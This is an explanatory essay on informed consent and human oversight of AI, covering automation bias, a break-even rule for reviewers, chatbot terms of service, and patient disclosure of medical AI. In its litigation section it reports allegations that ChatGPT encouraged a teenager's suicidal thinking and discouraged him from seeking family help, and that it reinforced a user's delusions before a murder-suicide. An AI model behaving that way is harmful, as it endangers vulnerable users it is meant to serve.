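# Human oversight of AI decisions and the limits of informed consent

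## What consent and human review are supposed to do

Informed consent and human oversight are two safeguards against harm from artificial intelligence. Informed consent is voluntary agreement by a competent person who understands the relevant facts. Human oversight means that a person can check, stop or change what an AI system decides or does. A hospital that uses diagnostic software may ask the patient to agree to its use, and may also have a radiologist review the result. Both safeguards are older than AI. Consent comes from medicine and medical research, while much of what researchers know about oversight comes from aviation, nuclear power and factory automation.

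The decision subject is the person a system makes a decision about. She is often not the system's user. For example, a suspect does not operate the software that police officers use to score her risk of reoffending. The user's consent is therefore not the subject's consent. The reviewer is the person who checks an output before, while or after it takes effect. A reviewer overrides the system by rejecting or changing its output, or by dismissing its warning.

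### Consent as respect and consent as protection

Hippocratic writers advised physicians to conceal most things from the patient. The opposite rule took hold in the twentieth century, partly because of the Nuremberg Code, which was written after the Nazi experiments and made voluntary consent a condition of research on human beings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* lists four conditions in the modern doctrine. The person asking for consent must disclose the relevant facts, and the person giving it must understand them, choose voluntarily, and be competent, meaning capable of making the decision. The law has more than one standard for how much to disclose: what the profession usually mentions, what a reasonable patient would find relevant, or what this particular patient would want to know given her own, perhaps unreasonable, idea of the good.

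The simplest reason to require informed consent is to protect patients. Patients care more about their own welfare than their doctors do and usually know their own interests better, so being able to refuse protects them from careless clinicians and hurried researchers. Since the 1970s, the more common reason given has been autonomy, the idea that people should be able to live by their own plans, whether or not those plans are good for them.

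Respecting a patient's autonomy can fail to protect the patient. The standard example is a competent adult Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion on religious grounds. Doctors who honour her refusal fully respect her choice but may let her die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a less familiar example of a patient who refuses a safe, urgent operation because he has misunderstood a simple medical fact. Medical practice still forbids forcing the operation on him, even though his refusal neither protects him nor reflects an informed choice.

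These people refuse, but the more common worry with AI is that people agree without understanding. This has long happened in medical research too. The philosophers Millum and Bromwich, in *Informed Consent* (2021), cite a 2001 survey of American cancer patients who had joined clinical trials. The survey found that 29% of the patients wrongly believed research had already proved the trial treatment was the best for their cancer, and another 40% were unsure. About 64% did not identify that taking part carried risks beyond those of standard treatment.

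On the usual view, consent is valid only if the person understands everything the researcher ought to disclose, so many of those patients did not give valid consent. Millum and Bromwich reject this view by comparing two cases. In both, a researcher tells a volunteer about two risks of a drug and adds that there may be unknown ones, and he agrees. In the first case those are the only risks she knows of, but in the second she knows of a third and hides it. The volunteer understands the same facts in both cases, yet his consent seems valid when nobody knew of the third risk and invalid when the researcher hid it. Millum and Bromwich conclude that the wrong lies in hiding the risk, and that disclosure exists mainly to prevent a kind of illegitimate control over the person who decides. In their view, the volunteer needs to understand only that he is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and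 what he is consenting to.

There is a reasonable reply to Millum and Bromwich. Few people think a doctor must explain a procedure to a patient who specializes in it, which suggests that the purpose of disclosure is comprehension. But the dispute is about whether a patient can validly consent without knowing about a risk, as Millum and Bromwich's view allows. Whichever side is right, her consent does not protect her from being injured by that risk.

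AI makes informed consent harder. In *Can AI be Consentful?*, Pistilli and Trevelin (2025) give the example of a voice actor who licenses recordings for audiobooks. He cannot foresee everything that a model trained on them might produce in his voice, such as political endorsements. He also cannot in practice withdraw, since removing the influence of his recordings could mean retraining the model. Being informed may also not be enough. In *Knowledge Isn't Power*, Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) argue that people respond to a robot's smile or gaze by instinct and may be unable to resist even when they know the robot feels nothing. The experiments they cite, such as one in which people followed a robot down a wrong turn in an evacuation exercise, show that robots can influence people. The further claim that full information would leave this influence intact is plausible but less well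 supported.

### Before, during and after

*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises the EU institutions' own use of personal data, defines oversight as requiring at least one person who actively monitors a system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. Laws that require oversight have their own definitions, but the practical differences are in when the person acts and who initiates the check.

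When review happens before a decision takes effect, the system's output is not acted on until a reviewer has approved or changed it. For example, a radiologist corrects an AI-written report before it reaches the patient's doctor. The EDPS considers real-time oversight the most consequential kind because the reviewer can still prevent harm.

In monitoring, the system acts by itself, as an automated insulin pump does, and a person watches and steps in when something goes wrong. That person has to notice the problem unprompted and in time, possibly after hours in which nothing happened. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) points out that people are poorly suited to long passive watching. It also describes "systemic" monitoring, in which safety officers follow a tool's performance over weeks and may restrict or retrain it. This can protect future patients, but it doesn't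 help those whose scans the tool has already misread.

An appeal comes after the decision, and the person affected usually has to start it. She must know that a machine was involved, and the EDPS notes that people might not always be aware of this. She also needs an explanation good enough to argue with. Appeals tend to reveal only errors that hurt the person appealing, since hardly anyone contests, for example, a loan that the bank should have refused.

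A reviewer may have the formal power to overrule a system and still be unable to use it. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sterz and colleagues argue that effective oversight requires a reviewer to have a means of intervening, enough information to judge the output, the freedom to act on that judgement, and intentions that fit the role. Poland's employment offices fell short on several of these conditions between 2014 and 2019. Advisers there could overrule an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories of support, but the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) describes heavy workloads, little training, and local managers who discouraged or forbade overrides.

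The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge objected in 1983 that engineers install an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is doing the job well. Sterz and colleagues report the same objection to human oversight of AI, since a major reason for building these systems is to outperform human experts. Whether oversight is worth having then depends on its purpose. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and the most demanding aim, human–AI synergy, in which a person and an AI together do better than either alone.

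### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or its silence, despite available evidence to the contrary. In an error of commission, a person does what the machine wrongly recommends. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) gives cockpit examples of both. In a simulated engine fire, an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning, and 75% of them complied even though other instruments contradicted the advice. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake. The example of omission is a pilot who lets the aircraft drift off its altitude because the autopilot raised no alarm, even though the altimeter is in plain view.

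The definition requires accessible contrary evidence, so a pilot who follows a wrong instruction when nothing accessible contradicts it has made an error but has not shown bias. Jovchevski and colleagues make a similar exception for people whose workload leaves no reasonable chance to check. They divide the remaining cases into a weak form, in which the person never looks at the contrary evidence, and a strong form, in which the person looks at it but defers to the machine anyway.

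Jovchevski and colleagues' evidence for the strong form includes an experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples with and without AI advice. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, an expert dropped an independent assessment in favour of the AI's contrary figure. The change improved the estimate 29 times and made a correct one wrong 38 times. Critics could object that an unsure pathologist is sensible to defer to a good system, and the experiment did not control for confidence. Jovchevski and colleagues answer that trust is excessive when it exceeds what the system's performance warrants, however the person feels. That seems right as a definition, but the good and bad changes were fairly evenly split, and it would be harsh to call all 38 bad ones lapses.

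People also err by trusting machines too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. After seeing a machine make mistakes, they tend to discount or override its advice, even when it demonstrably outperforms human judgement. A human check on an AI system can therefore fail because the reviewer accepts wrong outputs out of automation bias or rejects right ones out of algorithm aversion.

### The break-even rule

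Two rates measure these failures. The catch rate, *c*, is the share of the system's wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects. The false override rate, *f*, is the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer makes wrong. Experiments often report acceptance rates instead. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), for example, reports how often people accept correct advice and how often they accept incorrect advice, counting only cases in which they had first disagreed with the AI. Because of this restriction, the share of wrong advice that people reject in these cases is not the catch rate. Someone who initially disagrees with 70% of the wrong advice, and then rejects 60% of the wrong advice he disagreed with, has a catch rate of 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%.

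Take a yes/no decision and a system with accuracy *a*. It is right in a share *a* of cases, and the reviewer leaves a fraction 1 − *f* of those alone. It is wrong in a share 1 − *a*, and the reviewer repairs a fraction *c* of those. Accuracy after review is therefore

*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

Review changes accuracy by (1 − *a*)*c* − *af*, where *a* is the original accuracy, *c* is the share of errors that reviewers correct, and *f* is the share of correct outputs that they make wrong. Review therefore raises accuracy only if reviewers correct more errors than they introduce.

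Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 900 right. A reviewer corrects 50 of the 100 errors but also overturns 90 of the 900 correct decisions. That leaves 810 + 50 = 860 right, which is worse than having no reviewer. If the reviewer corrects the same 50 errors but overturns only 18 correct decisions, 932 are right. The catch rate is 50% in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the false override rate, which is 10% in the first case and 2% in the second.

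The test is harder to pass when the system is more accurate. The rule is equivalent to requiring that *c*/*f* exceed *a*/(1 − *a*), which rises steeply as errors become rare. The last column of the table shows results for the reviewer who catches half of all errors and spoils 2% of correct outputs.

| System accuracy | *c* must exceed | Right in 1,000 without review | Right in 1,000 after review |
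| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 4 × *f* | 800 | 884 |
| 90% | 9 × *f* | 900 | 932 |
| 95% | 19 × *f* | 950 | 956 |
| 99% | 99 × *f* | 990 | 975 |

This reviewer stops being useful once the system is more than about 96% accurate. At 99%, 1,000 outputs contain only ten errors, so even a reviewer who corrected all ten would improve the results only if they spoiled no more than nine of the 990 correct outputs.

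The table also favors human review by holding the catch rate fixed. According to *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), human inspectors miss rare targets disproportionately often, so a reviewer's catch rate may well fall as the system improves and errors become rarer. The same paper cites a model by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises with the AI's accuracy.

If the reviewer ignores the system and decides every case afresh, accuracy after review is the reviewer's own accuracy, so review makes decisions worse when the reviewer is less accurate than the system. A less accurate reviewer can still improve accuracy, but only by overriding the system selectively. In a yes/no decision, overriding a wrong answer always gives the right one, so review improves accuracy only if more than half of all overrides are correct.

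With more than two possible answers, a reviewer can also replace one wrong answer with another. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) measures the effects of overrides in this setting, using language models instead of a human reviewer. Ma and Zhang took a model's most frequent answer to each of 150 competition mathematics questions and replaced it when enough of eight further attempts agreed on a different answer. When the further attempts were computer programs, requiring five to agree corrected 2.81 wrong answers per 100 and made 0.67 correct ones wrong. Requiring six corrected 2.59 and made none wrong. When the attempts came from a more accurate second model, raising the requirement from five to eight reduced the corrections from 9.04 per 100 to 0.52. The strictest settings changed the answers to only a handful of questions, so those figures are uncertain.

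The trade-off is familiar from signal detection theory, the study of how observers tell a faint signal from noise. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to reviewers. Both *c* and *f* tend to go up if a reviewer is told to intervene at the slightest doubt, and both tend to go down if she is told to wait until she is certain. To raise one without the other, she has to get better at telling good outputs from bad, which takes skill or information she did not have before. Pooled experimental results on how often real reviewers manage this are mixed.

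### When one mistake is worse than the other

Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, though some often do more harm than others. Suppose a system is right in a fraction *a* of cases, and a reviewer corrects a fraction *c* of its errors but wrongly changes a fraction *f* of its correct outputs. Let *L* be the harm from an uncorrected error and *S* the harm from a correct output wrongly changed. Leaving aside the reviewer's time, review is worth having if (1 − *a*)*cL* exceeds *afS*.

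On a driverless train, for example, a detection system that misses a person on the track may kill them, while a false alarm, as *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) notes, might cause only a delay. Suppose, to keep the numbers from the earlier example, that an unrealistically bad system has reported the track clear 1,000 times and was wrong 100 times. A remote operator who can order the train to brake stops it for 50 of the 100 people the system missed, and stops it needlessly 90 times. Accuracy drops from 90% to 86%. But if a missed person counts as only ten times worse than a needless stop, the total harm falls from 1,000 units to 590, and review reduces harm at any ratio above 1.8.

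Accuracy can also rise while the harm from errors increases. Suppose the operator can cancel braking instead, and 900 of 1,000 stops were necessary. If she cancels 50 needless stops and 18 necessary ones, accuracy rises to 93.2%, but harm rises from 100 units to 230. An operator who can both order and cancel braking needs a separate count for each, because a single accuracy figure would not show whether her interventions were reducing harm or increasing it.

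This assumes that someone has decided how much worse one kind of error is than the other. The EDPS reports experiments by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals on AI-assisted hiring and lending, in which people tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. A loan officer who treats a bad loan as ten times worse than a wrongful refusal will override the AI's approvals more readily than its refusals, though the applicant she turns down would probably weigh the two errors differently.

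## Agreeing to a chatbot's terms of service

Before using a chatbot, people usually have to accept its terms of service, a contract that the company wrote and will not negotiate. This is probably the most common way people consent to AI. The user who accepts the terms is usually the person at risk, which avoids one of the problems described above. American courts generally enforce these contracts if the user clicked a button marked "I agree", even if she never opened the text.

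### What users accept

In *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, Newman and Sawicki (2026) examined the terms of 86 generative AI tools. They combined a venture-capital firm's list of the fifty most visited generative AI websites with a law firm's list of products its clients wanted to follow, then left out products that did not fit, such as cloud infrastructure. Research assistants downloaded the terms between January and May 2025, and at least two of them coded each contract by hand. Their percentages count every tool equally, so a small image editor has as much weight as ChatGPT.

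| What the terms claim to do | Share of the 86 tools |
| --- | --- |
| Exclude or limit warranties, the seller's promises about quality | 97.7% |
| Exclude whole categories of damages | 96.5% |
| Let the provider, but not the user, change the terms | 88.4% |
| Make the user cover some of the provider's losses | 87.2% |
| Exclude claims for negligence | 84.9% |
| Cap the damages a user can recover | 83.7% |
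| Send disputes to private arbitration instead of a court | 54.7% |
| Bar class actions | 51.2% |

These clauses are most harmful in combination. Newman and Sawicki imagine a user bound only by the clauses that more than half of the tools use. She could not take most disputes to court, claim for negligence, or rely on any promise the company made outside the contract. If she won anyway, she would probably receive no more than $100. Courts might refuse to enforce some of these clauses, but unenforceable clauses can still deter people. California has voided noncompete clauses in employment contracts since 1872, yet employers kept including them, and the clauses still affect workers' behavior.

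In 75 of the 86 contracts, the user must also indemnify the provider, meaning she repays it for certain losses, and in 60 of those, simply using the service can trigger the obligation. In 36 contracts, she guarantees that her use will not infringe anyone's copyright or similar rights, although she can't know in advance whether a generated picture will resemble a protected one. Newman and Sawicki give the example of a jury that awards a copyright owner $300,000 against a provider over ten images. The provider could then demand that sum from the user who requested the images. Only two of the 86 contracts commit the provider to covering the user instead.

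Newman and Sawicki partly accept the objection that no sensible company would bankrupt its paying customers, but they note that the record industry sued individual file-sharers, and that if a provider went bankrupt, its trustee might have a duty to collect. They cite no chatbot user who has received such a bill, so for now the danger is that the contracts allow one.

Some of the findings are good for users. Arbitration clauses and class action bans are less common than in an earlier survey of online contracts in other industries, which found them in 66% and 65% of contracts. Of the 47 tools that require arbitration, 36 let some claims go to court, most often a small-claims court. OpenAI lets new users opt out of arbitration within thirty days. Only one contract expressly makes the user pay the costs of a dispute. About two thirds of the tools let users keep any copyright in what they generate,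 and only four claim it outright for the provider. But most providers take a broad licence to use the output, and 73 take a licence to whatever the user uploads. Only five of those 73 limit their use of uploads to serving that user.

In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined the terms that a European consumer had to accept in November 2025 to use ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek and Mistral's Le Chat. None of the six providers promised accurate answers or a stable service, even to paying customers. All six made the user solely responsible for making sure that outputs complied with the provider's rules, and a user who broke those rules could lose her account. But the user does not control the model, the filters or the hidden instructions that the provider adds to her prompt, so if an answer breaks the rules, she can do little except reword the question.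 Mistral's terms also forbade customers to report a "serious incident" to the authorities unless AI law required it, but did not make clear whether this applied to ordinary consumers.

Users also agree to supply training data. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and concluded that all six appear to train on consumers' chats by default. Its finding on Amazon relied on a notice in the chat window, because the company's privacy policies did not mention the practice. Anthropic used to train only on the chats of people who had opted in, but in 2025 it switched to training on chats unless the user opts out. It keeps chats for thirty days if the user opts out and for five years otherwise. Pandit and colleagues add that a user who has opted out but clicks the thumbs-up or thumbs-down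 button still gives Anthropic that conversation for training.

People may also read the chats. Google tells Gemini users not to enter anything they would not want a reviewer to see. In September 2026 two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action that accuses OpenAI of misleading them about human review. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* (2026) reports their allegation that staff at outside companies read conversations without users' consent.

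### How many people read the terms

The best-known measurement of how many people read online terms predates chatbots. Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked people's browsing on software sellers' websites and published the results in 2014. Newman and Sawicki report that just 0.2% of the users opened the terms. Even fewer may have read them, since someone can open a contract and close it after a few seconds.

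In an experiment, Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked participants to join a fictitious social network whose terms required them to hand over their first-born child as payment. Most participants agreed, and very few noticed the clause. Anyone who read such an absurd clause would have remembered it, so the result is good evidence that people accepted the terms unread. Agreeing doesn't show that they would have given up a child, or that a court would have made them.

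Reading a chatbot's terms properly takes a while. ChatGPT's terms of use run to several thousand words. At 240 words a minute, an ordinary speed for an adult reading non-fiction, 4,000 words take about 17 minutes and 6,000 take 25. King and colleagues needed at least six documents to work out what OpenAI does with chats. If those six averaged 2,500 words, reading them would take another hour. Users would also have to check for changes, because 47 of the 86 contracts in Newman and Sawicki's survey let the provider change the terms without meaningful notice. Few people would spend this long on a contract they cannot negotiate, and it is hard to call those who don't careless.

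### Why reading would not be enough

A user who reads all the terms may still misunderstand them. Pandit and colleagues had two trained annotators answer the same 59 questions about the terms of each of six services. The annotators disagreed 86 times, on roughly one answer in four, mostly because one of them had missed or misread something. The documents were also hard to find. Microsoft's link to the Copilot terms led to a marketing page, and Google's terms pointed to a list of additional terms whose entry for Gemini led back to the same document.

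Many clauses apply only "to the extent permitted by law", so a user has to know the law to know what she has agreed to. Reading the terms can even mislead people. Newman and Sawicki cite an experiment by the legal scholar Tess Wilkinson-Ryan in which people who saw unenforceable terms became more likely to think the terms were binding.

Shorter contracts and plainer language could reduce both problems, but they would not help where nobody can describe the risk at the time of signing. A company cannot list everything its model might tell a particular person after months of conversation. All six providers that Pandit and colleagues studied also reserve the right to alter the service without notice, which could mean replacing the underlying model. A user who understood the whole contract might therefore end up talking to a different system from the one they agreed to use.

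Her consent may still be valid. By Millum and Bromwich's standard, a general warning that the chatbot "may make mistakes" would be adequate for unforeseen failures, but not for a specific danger that the company had already seen in its own tests or records and left out of the warning.

### The case for terms

A company with hundreds of millions of users cannot negotiate with each of them, so it uses a standard contract as an inexpensive way to settle who bears which risk. Some risks belong with the user, who knows whether the document she is uploading is confidential and whether she means to check a legal citation before filing it in court. If providers had to insure everyone against every use of a wrong answer, they would probably charge more or offer less for free.

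This argument is weaker for risks that the user cannot control. If a model reproduces a copyrighted picture in response to an innocent request, the provider could have prevented it more easily than the user, because the provider chose the training data and the filters. Making the user pay still keeps legal fees low, but it gives the provider less reason to fix the problem.

Economists have another argument for terms, which does not need most people to read them. If a few careful customers compare contracts and avoid the bad ones, sellers may improve the terms for everyone in order to keep those customers. The reading data make it possible to test this. Suppose a provider earns a profit of *m* on each customer, a harsh clause saves it *s* per customer, and a share *r* of customers read the clause and leave. Profit per original customer goes from *m* to (1 − *r*)(*m* + *s*), so the provider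 gains from the clause if

*s* > *mr*/(1 − *r*)

If the 0.2% who opened the software contracts had all left, *r* would be 0.002. For a customer worth $20, the clause would pay for itself if it saved over four cents. If one customer in ten left, it would have to save more than $2.22. Some people who open a contract do not read it, and some who read it stay, so sellers probably face even less pressure than they would if *r* were 0.002.

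The argument also assumes that sellers have to offer readers and non-readers the same contract, but AI companies give better terms to business customers, who are more likely to have lawyers. Providers typically leave these customers' data out of training by default, and OpenAI's promise to cover copyright claims extends to businesses and developers but not to ordinary ChatGPT users. So careful reading may well improve contracts only for the companies that do it.

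Some companies seem not to have read their own terms. Newman and Sawicki found that the terms of Janitor AI, a chatbot service, send disputes to the courts of "Netherlands County", California, which does not exist. Adept AI, a startup outside their sample, published terms governed by the laws of "[State/Country]", a placeholder it never filled in. If many customers read terms carefully, they would have caught these errors quickly.

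Publicity may work better than comparison shopping. OpenAI let search engines index chats that users had shared, and dropped the feature after a backlash. One journalist can start a backlash, but only if people can see the problem and care about it, and an indemnity clause is unlikely to get the same attention. Newman and Sawicki therefore doubt that better disclosure or stricter consent rules would do much. They want lawmakers to void the most one-sided clauses and penalise companies that keep using them. This would protect users who never open the contract, although it would also remove some clauses that informed users might have accepted for a lower price.

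### Terms as a defence in *Raine v. OpenAI*

Companies rely on users' consent in court. In a privacy suit over the sharing of ChatGPT prompts with third parties, OpenAI argued that the plaintiff had no claim because she had accepted its terms and privacy policy (MediaPost, *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit*, 2026). This defence depends on the company having shown her the terms properly. In August 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that xAI could not use its terms to move a privacy suit over its chatbot Grok to Texas, because Grok's sign-up and chat screens did not give reasonably conspicuous notice of them (Kim, *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*, 2026).

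Matthew and Maria Raine filed *Raine v. OpenAI* in San Francisco in August 2025, four months after their sixteen-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They allege that he started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to confide in it, and that its replies encouraged his suicidal thinking and discouraged him from turning to his family. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring software flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm, yet nothing ended the conversations. Their claims include defective design, failure to warn and negligence.

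OpenAI denied responsibility in its answer of November 2025. It argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT, since its terms required anyone under 18 to have a parent's permission and prohibited using the product for self-harm or bypassing its safety measures. It also cited the clause under which people use ChatGPT at their own risk and agree not to treat its output as their only source of truth. It said that ChatGPT had told Adam more than 100 times to seek help.

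The at-your-own-risk clause looks like the weakest part of this defence. California law lets minors cancel most contracts they make, and OpenAI itself argues that Adam was not allowed to use the service without permission. A defendant may plead conflicting arguments, but it is awkward for OpenAI to say both that Adam had no right to accept the terms and that he is bound by them.

The misuse argument does not need a valid contract, because it treats the terms more like the instructions that come with a power tool. But misuse generally excuses a manufacturer only when the manufacturer could not have foreseen it, and a company that prohibits using its chatbot for self-harm has foreseen that some people will try. OpenAI's rule may help to show that Adam ignored an instruction, but it also suggests that OpenAI knew about the danger.

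The repeated advice to seek help is better evidence for OpenAI, since it appeared during the dangerous conversations and not months earlier on a sign-up page. But if the Raines are right about the other replies, those replies undermined that advice. A court would then have to decide whether OpenAI designed the product with reasonable care, and the terms of service provide little evidence of that.

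The wider litigation was unresolved at the end of 2026. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counted 33 coordinated suits against OpenAI in December. Charbel Habib, whose son Mathias died at fifteen, filed one of them. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026) describes families who did not yet know whether the law could hold the company responsible.

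Some plaintiffs never accepted any terms. Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her after ChatGPT allegedly reinforced his delusions, was not the user, and her estate is suing OpenAI (Legal Newsline, *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, 2026). States can also sue in their own right, and a user's promise to arbitrate does not ordinarily bind them when they do. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general filed separate suits against OpenAI, which Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, compare to the states' earlier claims against Meta.

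### Reminders that the user is talking to a machine

A warning can also appear during the conversation. California's SB 243, a law on companion chatbots that took effect in January 2026, requires operators to tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think the chatbot was human. Operators must always tell this to users they know are minors. By default, they must also remind these users at least every three hours during a continuing conversation that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. The law also requires a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service, and allows people injured by a violation to sue.

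Telling people that they are dealing with a machine can greatly change their behaviour if they did not already know. In a 2019 field experiment, Xueming Luo and colleagues had chatbots make sales calls to customers of a financial company. When the chatbot disclosed at the start of the call that it was a machine, purchases fell by about 80%. The experiment does not show that these customers made better decisions, since they may have turned down a good offer only because they disliked talking to a bot.

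Other evidence suggests that people can believe the label and still be influenced by the message. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed about 1,600 Americans persuasive messages on public policy, attributed by label to an AI, to a human expert or to nobody. Most people believed the labels, but the messages changed their opinions by about the same amount in every group. This fits Berzuk and colleagues' argument that knowing a robot has no feelings may not stop people from responding to its smile.

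Reminding users that a chatbot is an AI might also do harm. Yidan Yin and colleagues (2024) found that AI-written messages made people feel more heard than human-written ones, but that people felt less heard when they learned that an AI had written the message. That loss could be useful for someone who is becoming too attached to a chatbot, but it could also take a source of comfort away from someone who is lonely and in distress without replacing it. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study how people use companion chatbots, argue that mandatory reminders could make isolated users feel more alone. Their concern is plausible, but they infer it from related research, not from a trial of reminders.

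None of these experiments tested a reminder every three hours on teenagers who talk to a companion chatbot daily, so they are only indirect evidence about SB 243. Still, the reminder seems unlikely to help much, because people who choose a companion chatbot normally know that it is software. The Raines' case does not depend on Adam having mistaken ChatGPT for a person. A teenager who talks to a chatbot for forty minutes every night may also never reach the three-hour mark. The law's procedure for suicidal users is more promising because it responds to what users write, however long they have been online.

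## Patients asked to consent to AI in their care

Consent is more likely to be informed in a clinic than on a chatbot's sign-up page. A doctor explains the treatment in person and owes the patient a legal duty of care. The patient can ask questions and can often refuse one part of her care while keeping the rest. Even so, many patients misunderstand what they agree to.

### What people understand after ordinary consent

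The best evidence on what patients understand when they consent comes from clinical trials, which normally require written consent. *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) pooled 103 studies that tested what participants, or the parents of child participants, had understood.

| What participants understood | Share | 95% confidence interval |
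| --- | --- | --- |
| They could withdraw at any time | 75.8% | 70.6–80.3 |
| They were taking part in research | 74.7% | 68.8–79.8 |
| Taking part was voluntary | 74.7% | 67.9–80.5 |
| The potential benefits | 74.0% | 65.0–81.3 |
| The purpose of the study | 69.6% | 63.5–75.1 |
| The potential risks and side effects | 67.0% | 57.4–75.4 |
| Confidentiality | 66.2% | 55.3–75.7 |
| Other treatment was available if they withdrew | 64.1% | 53.7–73.4 |
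| The trial was comparing treatments | 62.9% | 45.5–77.5 |
| The treatment might not work | 62.4% | 50.1–73.2 |
| At least one risk, which they could name | 54.9% | 43.3–65.0 |
| What a placebo is | 53.3% | 38.4–67.6 |
| Randomization | 52.1% | 41.3–62.7 |

About a quarter of participants did not understand that they could leave the trial at any time. Nearly half did not understand randomization, in which chance rather than the doctor decides who gets which treatment. In any one trial, the share who understood everything cannot exceed the share who understood the hardest item, and it may be much lower.

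These are rough averages of very different studies. People did better on several items when they chose from listed answers than when they answered in their own words, so Tam and colleagues suspect that closed questions overstate understanding. Some studies, though, questioned people months or years after they had signed, so they partly measured memory. Critically ill patients were less likely to understand the nature of the study or to name a risk, which is worrying because they often have the most at stake. A later review, *The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021), also found that patients' comprehension was limited.

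Understanding did not improve over the thirty years the studies cover. Tam and colleagues suggest that trials may have become harder to explain, that researchers may not have tried hard enough, or that people may already understand as much as they can. The last explanation fits poorly with a meta-analysis they cite, in which clearer forms and longer discussions raised understanding, though multimedia presentations did not.

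Asking patients to repeat the information back also seems to help a little. In a randomised trial published in 2010, Aaron Fink and colleagues tested this with surgical patients at seven American veterans' hospitals. Patients who repeated the information scored about 71% on a comprehension test, compared with 68% for the others. A longer conversation is a more promising remedy, but doctors have little time for one.

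### Whether doctors must mention AI

Cohen (2020), in *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a man with prostate cancer whose doctor recommends surgery over monitoring the tumour. The doctor explains the operation and its risks at length but does not mention that an AI system recommended it after analysing the patient's records.

Cohen concludes that American courts would generally not hold the doctor liable for not telling the patient about the AI. Consent law is mostly about the treatment, and the patient knows the risks of the operation. A court might decide otherwise if he had asked about AI, if the system was especially opaque, if it played an unusually large part in the decision, or if the hospital used it to cut costs. Even then, Cohen is not certain that the law would require disclosure.

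Opponents of a general duty to disclose point out that doctors do not list every colleague or textbook they consult. In the focus groups described in *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a bioinformatician asked whether surgeons should also need permission for the type of suture they use. Physicians in the groups worried about overwhelming patients and adding paperwork.

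*Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency* (2026) replies that AI is unlike a colleague. Its reasoning is hard to explain, the evidence that it helps patients is inconsistent, and it usually prompts doctors to act when they have not asked for advice. The first reason is fairly weak, since doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work. The last is stronger, because a patient may trust her doctor to pick a good colleague to consult, but the doctor probably did not pick the software.

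Some patients also have particular reasons to want to know about AI in their care. *Race in the Machine*, a law review article, argues that people of colour should be told about medical AI because it probably encodes the unequal care they have received in the past. A warning would let a Black patient refuse a biased tool, but it would not make the tool fairer to those who accept it. Spector-Bagdady and London (2025), in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, call for separating questions of autonomy from those of welfare and justice. A hospital that knows its software works badly for some patients should fix the software or stop using it, regardless of what the hospital tells those patients.

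How much say a patient should have depends on what she objects to. *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* (2026) argues that patients have strong claims over their bodies and their health information, but less clear claims over the tools a doctor uses to think. On this view, a patient who objects to an outside company holding her records has a better case than one who simply dislikes AI.

Some legislators have gone further than the American courts. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Act has required disclosure when a patient interacts directly with an AI system, and a 2025 Italian law requires it whenever a doctor uses AI in a patient's care. Cohen's imaginary patient never interacts directly with the system, so only the Italian rule would cover him.

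Patients say they want to know when AI is involved in their care, although telling them can reduce their trust in the doctor. In a 2024 experiment, Moritz Reis and colleagues showed about 2,300 people identical medical advice and varied only the label. People rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic when it was labeled as involving AI, even alongside a doctor, and they were less willing to follow it. If the advice is good, disclosure could leave some patients worse off. But a doctor who keeps quiet so that her patient will comply exercises the kind of illegitimate control that Millum and Bromwich think disclosure exists to prevent.

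### How doctors ask patients about a scribe

An AI scribe records a medical visit and drafts the doctor's note. In the pilot described in *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology*, doctors first confirmed that everyone in the room agreed, then pressed a button in a phone app and left it running. The draft was usually ready for review less than a minute after the visit. PYMNTS's *As AI Listens In on Doctor Visits, States Are Writing the Rules* reports that one vendor, Abridge, supports more than 100 million clinical conversations a year.

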